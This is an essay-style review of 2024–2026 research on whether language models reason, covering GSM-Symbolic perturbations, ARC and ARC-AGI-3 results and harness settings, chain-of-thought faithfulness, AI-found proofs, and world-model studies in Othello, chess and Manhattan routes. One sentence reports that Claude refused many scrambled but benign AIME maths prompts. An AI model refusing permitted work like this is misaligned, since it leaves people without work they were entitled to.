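GSM8K is a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems that need only the four basic operations. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, turned 100 of these problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. It also made some problems harder by adding clauses. A question about the price of a phone call, for example, gained a further price change after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. A final set added a remark that has no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice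 as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 95% | 89% | 66% |
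| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not reasoning formally but matching problems to patterns in their training data. The column for new names and numbers is the cleanest test of this claim but gives it the weakest support, since the small models lost a few points and GPT-4o lost none. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the statistics treated each model's score on the original problems as exact, although it was based on only 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

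The extra clauses make a problem longer as well as less familiar, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether models rely on recall or accumulate errors over more steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps rises, but a noise threshold of the kind Raju and Netrapalli propose would have the same effect.

Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem, by contrast, lowers accuracy by far too much to be luck, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem did not generally fix this. One of o1-preview's mistakes is hard to excuse on the grounds that every number in a school problem is there to be used. The question asked what Liam should pay *now* for his school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The model subtracted the 10% because it matched a phrase to an operation without checking whether the question called for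 it.

Later models mostly do not make this mistake. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems. Distracting context made only GPT-4o-mini collapse, not OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts differ from Apple's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher test in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They scrambled problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways, for example by reversing the letters of every word, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, or interleaving two problems word by word. The prompt always explained how to undo the scrambling. The strongest commercial models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the prompts. Models whose weights are public lost up to 54% of their accuracy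 on average.

This is good evidence that the best models do not depend on how the text looks. It is weaker evidence that they are not recalling solutions, because a model that unscrambles the prompt is left with an ordinary competition problem from 2024 or 2025, and it may have seen the solution.

Models are still sensitive to the surface form of a problem. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 15 points on average with thinking switched on, and by less with it off. Some of that drop may come from lost information, since a typing error can make a word unrecoverable. People also do worse on some logic problems when the wording is unfamiliar, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that a solver lacks a general procedure.

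### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also keep a high score by using a rule that happens to work. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one.

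Mitchell's group looked for such shortcuts in the best-known test of abstract reasoning, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. It consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. When a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC at its high-effort setting, many people took the score as a sign of general reasoning.

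*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, an easier relative of ARC with 480 puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". The models mostly received the puzzles as tables of numbers standing for colours, and had to supply the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. Four annotators who sorted the same sample agreed about 85% of the time.

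In one puzzle the solver has to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but it relies on the size of the numbers, which are only labels for colours.

At medium effort, o3 got 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But in the version where o3 could also run code, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

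The comparison with people is rough. People saw coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they too would use the order of the numbers if given only the tables. About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. The models also may not have used the rules they stated, although the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

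The study also shows less than the premise requires. "Return the second smallest of the rarest numbers" is a general procedure, and Claude applied it correctly. It isn't the rule the designers wanted, but three or four examples usually fit more than one rule. The result is a good reason to expect models to generalise differently from people, but a much weaker reason to think they have no rules. The problem was reversed when the models had to work from images, where o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

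A small follow-up by Beger and colleagues bears more directly on recall. They replaced the ten digits in the ARC tables with ten symbols such as ! and @, leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They conclude that training on ARC has fitted the model to the usual digits. But accuracy would have fallen to near zero if the model had depended entirely on those digits, so most of what GPT-5.2 had learned carried over.

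### Using the same rule in several ways

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models for this ability. For each of 400 public ARC puzzles, the model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

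The three American models filled in 84% to 89% of the grids. All five models did much worse when they had to pass all five tasks on the same puzzle, scoring 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, as the researchers say, because five tasks give five chances to fail. Another part is inconsistency. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had first passed completely, asking it the five different tasks once each exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while asking it one task five times exposed a failure 20.2% of the time. Most of the unreliability therefore appears even when the task stays the same, which looks more like the model applying a rule with some mistakes than having a skill tied to one format.

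The researchers also stress that when a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. That figure adds little, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The models ran mostly at low effort, and no group of people has taken the same five-part test.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested models with public weights on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%.

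If the model either found the right rule and applied it without error or failed to find it, it would solve all ten grids 63% of the time and at least one grid 63% of the time. If every grid were an independent attempt with a 63% chance of success, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time and at least one almost always. The actual shares fall between these extremes, so the model often seems to have a rule that works on only some grids, or to have the right rule but apply it inconsistently.

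Mondorf and colleagues also examined the numbers the model computes internally after reading a puzzle's examples. They measured how often these numbers are closer together for two puzzles that need the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for two that need different operations. In the middle layers this happened 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the figure hardly fell when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model groups puzzles partly by the operation they need, not just by how they look. They have not shown that the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

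### What the chain of thought is evidence of

People who believe that models reason often point to the chain of thought, which reads like a person working through a problem. Several experiments suggest that the chain does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's laboratory found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower its score on a formal reasoning task. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, rows of dots could substitute for readable steps. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models' chains had very little effect on their answers to maths questions.

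*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) locates the point in a chain of thought after which further steps stop helping. On GSM8K problems, this point came at about the fifth of six steps, and in one model the later steps interfered with a correct answer. But the models' internal states kept tracking the logic of the task after that point.

The chain still helps, since DeepSeek-V3.2 could barely follow more than one link without it. But the ordinary meaning of its tokens may not be the reason. Whether a chain looks sensible or muddled is therefore poor evidence of whether the model followed a procedure, which weakens some of what Apple inferred from the length and content of Claude's chains.

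The correctness of the final answer, by contrast, does not depend on how the model arrived at it. A proof can be valid even if the notes that came with it are false.

### Three proofs nobody could have recalled

In 2026 AI systems settled three famous open problems, which is the strongest evidence against the premise. The systems could not have memorised the solutions, because none existed yet.

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model solved it in May in one attempt and, by Bubeck's account, without a proof checker. OpenAI published an account of the model's chain of thought, but Quanta Magazine notes that this was a "rewritten summary" that two human experts prepared with another OpenAI model. Given the doubts about chains of thought, the summary is weak evidence of how the model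 found the solution, though the solution's validity does not depend on it.

The Unique Games Conjecture, from 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that no fast method can distinguish puzzles where almost all the rules can hold together from puzzles where almost none can, unless NP-hard problems are easy. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new.

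The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. It took the most human help of the three, because Alpöge guided Claude for months.

A defender of approximate retrieval can answer that a new proof may still consist of old pieces, with the model recalling lemmas and standard moves and combining them. This is surely partly true, as it is for human mathematicians. But combining the pieces is the hard part. The pieces of these problems had been in the literature for years or decades, and specialists who knew them well could not put them together. If Moshkovitz is right, one of the essential pieces wasn't in the literature. If retrieval can do this, it is a theory of how reasoning works rather than an alternative to reasoning.

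Of the three results, the Riemann proof is the weakest evidence that a model can reason without help, since a mathematician steered the model and a program rejected its errors. The unit distance result is the strongest. In each case the public sees the success but not the failed attempts at other problems, so the proofs show what the systems can do but give little evidence of how often they do it.

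### How far checkable answers explain the success

Kambhampati replies that mathematics and programming are special because a program can check the answers and training can reward the right ones. A model then learns what successful steps look like without having to learn a general way of reasoning, and a checker can filter out its mistakes.

This convincingly explains why models improved fastest in these fields, but it is weaker evidence that what they learned is recall. Knowing that a reward produced a skill doesn't settle what the skill consists of. Students also learn mathematics from teachers who mark their answers, and nobody concludes from this that the students only imitate.

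Checking during the work doesn't explain the proofs either. Lean can verify that a step follows from the previous ones, but not that it leads anywhere. At any point in a proof there are endless valid steps, nearly all of them pointless, so a system that couldn't judge which were promising would never finish. That judgment has to come from the model, or in the Riemann case from the model and Alpöge together. In the unit distance case, if Bubeck's account is right, there was no checker.

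The reply is much stronger as a warning about other fields. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about medical judgement or legal argument, where nobody can mark a million attempts automatically and a shortcut like the ruler in the photographs may go undetected for years. Mitchell cares about shortcuts because people want a system to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust its next answer.

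The premise is therefore wrong as a general claim about what these systems can do, but partly right about how consistently they do it. The best models still lose accuracy when symbols replace digits, and a model that has found a rule may apply it to only seven grids out of ten. A model doing mathematics also has the rules in advance, in definitions and axioms it has read many times, whereas a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games has to discover them by acting.

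## Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what the objects on the screen are, what the keys do and what counts as winning. The set comes closer than any other current test to the general inference that the critics say language models lack. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released the games in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By December a model had scored 100%. Some of that rise came from better models and some from a change in the software the testers used to run them, and the two causes have very different implications for the critique.

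### The earlier ARC tests

For five years, bigger pretraining runs failed to solve the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that models without a chain of thought still did poorly on them in March 2026. Heavy use of inference compute raised scores. OpenAI's o3-preview passed 75% in December 2024 and reached 88% at its high-effort setting. The price then fell quickly. According to The Decoder, the company Poetiq reports scoring more than 40% with an open model for less than a cent a puzzle. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. The foundation suspects that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving an ARC puzzle,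 Gemini 3 called the number 3 green, which is ARC's usual colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

### How the games work

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. A game has at least six levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

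The designers used only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist, shapes can rotate, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game new. They judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. To check that nobody could get past the tutorial level by luck, they ran long sequences of random moves.

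Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder, and the designers made them unlike the public ones so that practising on the public set would help as little as possible.

In the public game cd82, the player has a container, some paint and a target picture in the top-left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it, and the direction the container faces determines which side takes the colour. To win a level, the player has to turn the container the right way before each dip until the result matches the picture.

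A new player knows none of this. By trying the keys, the player learns that one turns the container and another applies paint. The player then has to see that the two effects combine, guess that the picture in the corner is the goal, and plan an order of turns and dips. The only confirmation is that the level ends. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that eight of 11 people finished all six levels, while the other three completed two at most.

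### Scoring against people

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as people to complete a level gets 25% for it. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more, and the sixth has six times the weight of the first. The weights of the six levels in cd82 add up to 21, so a model that completes only the first level, in as many actions as people take, scores 1/21, or 4.8%, for the game. If it takes five times as many actions as people, the limit in official runs, it scores 0.2%. A model can therefore score below 1% even if it completes more than one level in a hundred.

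The foundation got its value of h from members of the public in San Francisco, who played each game once, without instructions or practice. About ten people tried each game. The foundation paid each person $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they finished. It kept a game only if at least two people completed it.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person solves them all. People finished 145 of the 342 recorded plays of the public games, or 42%. Two of 14 people finished the hardest game, bp35. The baseline h is the median among people who completed the level, so those who got stuck do not lower it. OpenAI has estimated from the same records that the average tester would score about 48%. A model that scores 100% is therefore doing as well as a typical person who succeeds, and considerably better than the typical player.

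### What GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing. It wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

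The most common problem was that a model observed the effects of its actions correctly but never formed a correct theory of the game. In the game cd82, Opus discovered by its fourth action that one key turns the container, and by its sixth that another applies paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container first and then dip it to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation, or as the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It. In ls20, the player has to transform a symbol before reaching the goal, but GPT-5.5 concluded that the game was Breakout, with a paddle and bricks, and used its moves to test that idea.

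The models often learned nothing from winning a level, or learned something false. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleports the character it controls, an error that didn't prevent it from winning. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus settled on a theory early and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, including the right ones, but did not settle on any of them. In the game ar25, it correctly identified that movements were mirrored, then switched to ideas based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

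This looks like strong support for the critique's second premise, because a system that works by approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati describes it, would make the same mistake GPT-5.5 made with Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that the analysis would encourage critics for that reason, and added that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake.

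But nobody had compared the models' mistakes with people's. Most people who played the public games did not finish them, and some may have held on to false theories too. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, a 2026 dataset of people thinking aloud as they play, now makes that comparison possible. GPT-5.5 also did not return its reasoning in the official runs, so the foundation studied it in a special mode that drew out more explanation. As a result, the behaviour the foundation analysed differed slightly from the behaviour it scored.

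### What the harness was hiding

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI published a reply, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's staff watched it play and concluded that much of the problem lay in the harness, the software between the model and the game.

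After every move, the harness deleted Sol's private chain of thought. It kept Sol's earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 frames. In the public game vc33, people take about 50 actions to complete the sixth level alone.

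OpenAI changed both things, using settings that it offers to all its customers and uses in ChatGPT. One setting keeps the model's earlier reasoning. The other, compaction, summarises older material when the record gets too long, instead of throwing it away. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. With the new settings, Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

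Because the model had not changed, this finding is more important to the critique than the score alone. Sol could already learn that game, but the test setup hid this ability. The foundation had written that people and models received identical information. That was true of the screen and the instructions, but people could also remember their thinking from earlier moves.

The finding also casts doubt on the diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A player who forgets their reasoning after every move will naturally keep reconsidering what kind of game it is. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) provides better evidence. In that study, GPT-5.5 wrote each game's rules as a Python program, checked the program against everything it had seen, and planned with it before moving. It scored 58% on the public games and finished 15 of the 25. The prompts contained no game-specific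 information. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 0.43% and 58%.

Memory loss doesn't explain all the failures. Opus stuck to its false theories rather than forgetting them, and OpenAI tested only its own model. The guess in the Breakout episode was also bad from the start, whatever happened to it later.

### ARC Prize's answer

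The foundation had a good reason to keep its harness plain. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. In a variant of the game tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness built by people who know the games can contain their understanding of them, and the score then reflects that understanding as well as the model's ability.

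Chollet accepted that OpenAI's settings were different. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the test but allowing general settings open to all customers. He acknowledged that different settings make companies' scores harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The comparison in the article's headline is also problematic because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, whereas Claude Opus 5's 30.2% was about four times a record set on the harder semi-private ones.

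The foundation now reports two scores. One uses its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses its Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the first such results in September, and Faisal reports the foundation's December figures.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
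|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | — |

GPT-6 Astra's result settled whether OpenAI's finding would hold on games the company had not seen. It also surprised the foundation, which had expected an AI able to finish the games to need many more moves than people. At its highest effort setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Under the Standard harness, it wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

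### Better models, more thinking or better memory

The foundation ran Astra at six settings for how much it thinks before each move, which allows a direct look at inference compute:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

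Under the Standard harness, more thinking generally helped a great deal, although the foundation doesn't explain the odd result at the bottom. The whole test also cost less at maximum effort ($26,098) than at medium ($48,090). With the Provider Adapter, extra thinking made almost no difference. Astra scored 96.7% even with no reasoning. It had little or no hidden reasoning to keep at that setting, so most of the gain there probably came from how the adapter handles the record of earlier moves.

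These results complicate the third premise, that more compute does not remove the failures. The failures did disappear, but in OpenAI's July experiment they shrank while the model used less compute, because it stopped repeating work. It would have been wrong to treat Sol's 7.8% as a limit of scaling or to prescribe longer chains of thought. The rise from 0.43% to 62.7% under the foundation's own harness must have come largely from training, but OpenAI has not separated the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods or data. Size is also not the only route to better scores. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch, tiny by current standards, scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

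The second premise, that models lack general reasoning, is weaker. Astra worked out the rules and goals of dozens of games it had never seen, in fewer moves than people take, and it could not have done so without general reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute Astra's score to heavy optimisation of the prompts. But according to the foundation, the adapter preserves reasoning and summarises old material, and neither function gives the model any information about the games.

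A more serious worry is that developers could have trained their models on thousands of similar games in the five months between the games' launch and Astra's release. The foundation warned of this when it launched the test, and believes that developers did the same with both earlier tests. The private games are unlike the public ones, so this training would have helped only if it taught the models something fairly general about exploring a small world with hidden rules. That skill might not extend to tasks that look less like games.

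Outsiders could check this by changing the games. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes controlled variations, some that keep a task's underlying structure and some that alter it, to see whether a model's behaviour changes only when the structure does. In cd82, one version might replace the container and paint with other shapes and colours, and another might make each dip colour the opposite side. A player who has understood the game should have no trouble with the first version and should notice the changed rule in the second within a few moves.

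A perfect score leaves much untested because every game has fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. The foundation therefore does not count Astra's result as proof of AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just discovering rules that someone else wrote.

The games also don't require a physical body. A player has to act in order to learn, but only by pressing one of a few keys and looking at a grid. Astra's success therefore counts against the claim that a system needs a body to learn rules from the consequences of its own actions. People pick up the designers' core knowledge of objects, gravity and collisions through years of moving about in the world, and Astra's success doesn't show how much of it a model can acquire in other ways.

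## World models, and whether text-trained systems have them

The critique's fourth premise is that language models fail because they lack a world model. The term has no settled meaning. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, among other things. In this debate, the term usually means a record of a situation's current state and a rule for how each action changes that state. A system with both can predict what an action will do without taking it, and plan by comparing its predictions.

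In the Tower of Hanoi, the state is which peg each disk is on. Disks on the same peg can be stacked in only one order, so a list of each disk's peg describes the whole position. Three disks have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states, and eight disks have 6,561. A move changes one disk's entry in the list, and a disk can move only if no smaller disk is on its current peg or the peg it is going to. A player who knows the state and this rule can try moves mentally, discard the illegal ones and look for a sequence that ends with every disk on peg C. A player who has lost track of the state has to guess, even if they know the rule.

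### Explicit, internal and behavioural world models

An explicit world model is a part of a program that somebody can open and read. In his late June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus uses the term this way for "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of the things in some part of the world. Examples include a database of people and a video game's record of where each character is and what they carry.

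The MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum proposes something similar in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He would write a system's beliefs about a situation as a probabilistic program, which represents uncertain facts and calculates what follows from them. A language model would translate between ordinary sentences and the program, and the program would do the reasoning.

An internal world model is a pattern in the numbers that a neural network computes. Because nobody builds it in, researchers have to look for it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for one in a network trained on the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022).

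Researchers can test whether a system has a behavioural world model without examining its internals, by checking whether its choices fit together as they would if it had one accurate picture of the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) run tests of this kind in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about behavioural world models in *General agents contain world models*.

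Much of the disagreement comes from using "world model" in these two senses. Marcus mostly means an explicit model when he says language models don't have one, while researchers who answer that they have found one mostly mean an internal model, so both can be right.

### Marcus's argument

Marcus thinks the lack of world models is more fundamental than the reasoning failures in the Apple paper. He argues, in part, that a programmer can point to where ordinary software stores all its information about a person, and to the code that updates it, but nobody can do that in a language model. This is true, but it shows only that the model has no explicit record. The network might still store and update such information in a form that people can't easily read.

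The rest of his argument is based on errors, especially in chess. A model can get through the opening by recalling common sequences, but by the middle of a game it usually faces a position nobody has written about, and it starts making illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pinned pawn, which would have exposed its own king. Mathieu Acher, a French computer scientist, got o3 to make an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another.

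These games test memory as well as knowledge of the rules. A model that receives only a list of moves has to rebuild the board from it every turn, as people do in blindfold chess, and few beginners could manage that. The illegal moves show that the models lost track of the position, but not whether a model can represent a chess position at all.

Chess results have improved a lot since then. In *LLM Chess* (2025), only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when models could ask for a list of legal moves. At low effort, o3 earned a beginner's rating of 758. By autumn 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* put GPT-6 Astra at about 2,000, the level of a good club player. The ranking also lists what appear to be legal-move rates of 99.5% for Astra and 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

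If illegal attempts were independent, a legal-move rate of 98.2% would give a model a 48% chance of getting through 40 moves without one, and a rate of 99.5% would give it an 82% chance. Marcus is still right that an experienced player does better. In chessbenchllm, the model sees the current board on every turn and gets one retry. The figures therefore show that the models know the rules fairly well, but they don't measure whether the models can keep track of a board unaided.

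Marcus's other examples are harder to check because each is a single episode with a model from 2025. Grok 3 lost at tic-tac-toe in four moves when he replaced X and O with Y and Z, and it went on playing after he had three in a row. ChatGPT described the American actor Harry Shearer as British, although Shearer's Wikipedia page gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. Claude, running a small shop at Anthropic, agreed that a staff discount made little sense because 99% of its customers were staff, but was offering discounts again within days.

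The tic-tac-toe failure would be surprising in a model that can finish the games of ARC-AGI-3. The errors about Shearer and the discounts are different because they involve keeping facts and decisions consistent over time, and winning games is little evidence of that ability. Tenenbaum gives a broader example of the same unevenness, in which GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME mathematics competition but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

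Marcus also argues that understanding a story means building a model of its people and objects. A reader of the children's novel *Farmer Boy*, for example, keeps track of who has the wallet and who is accusing whom. The evidence on this kind of tracking now counts against him. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that small language models can track entities through realistic stories better than people do.

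### A board inside an Othello network

Marcus allows one exception to his claim, writing that the only "solid result" he knows of concerns Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a straight line between it and another disc of the same colour. A disc can change colour many times, so you cannot read the state of the board directly from a list of moves.

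Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on such lists. It had only eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. Its training included neither the rules nor any indication that there was a board. Its only task was to predict a legal next move, and in the main version the games consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no strategy to copy.

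The researchers then trained a small separate program, called a probe, on the numbers the network computed after each move. The probe could work out from those numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Because a probe may find information that the network never uses, they also altered the numbers to represent a board with one disc changed. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

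Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found a simpler pattern in the same network (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the network's activations, can recover the board if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

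So a network can build a model of a situation from sequences of symbols alone. Marcus doubts that this extends to more complicated games or open-ended settings. Chess and Othello have small boards and fixed rules, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the world.

### New York taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues argue that a system can make legal moves without any world model. They imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns of 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

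They therefore test consistency. Suppose two drivers reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination. They are in the same state, so the same continuations are open to both. The compression score is the share of such pairs of routes after which a model allows the same continuations. A companion test checks whether the model allows different continuations when the states differ.

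Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on routes through Manhattan, with no ordinary text. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each route was written as a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". In initial tests, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A probe could identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

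The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn picked at random, making sure the model could still reach the destination.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Parameters | Compression score | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
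| Shortest, with varying traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Unlike a driver who knows the city, the model trained on shortest routes often could not recover from one wrong turn. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, explains in Brodsky's *How smart is machine intelligence?* that good directions are misleading because it is hard to imagine a person who can find their way around New York without understanding its map.

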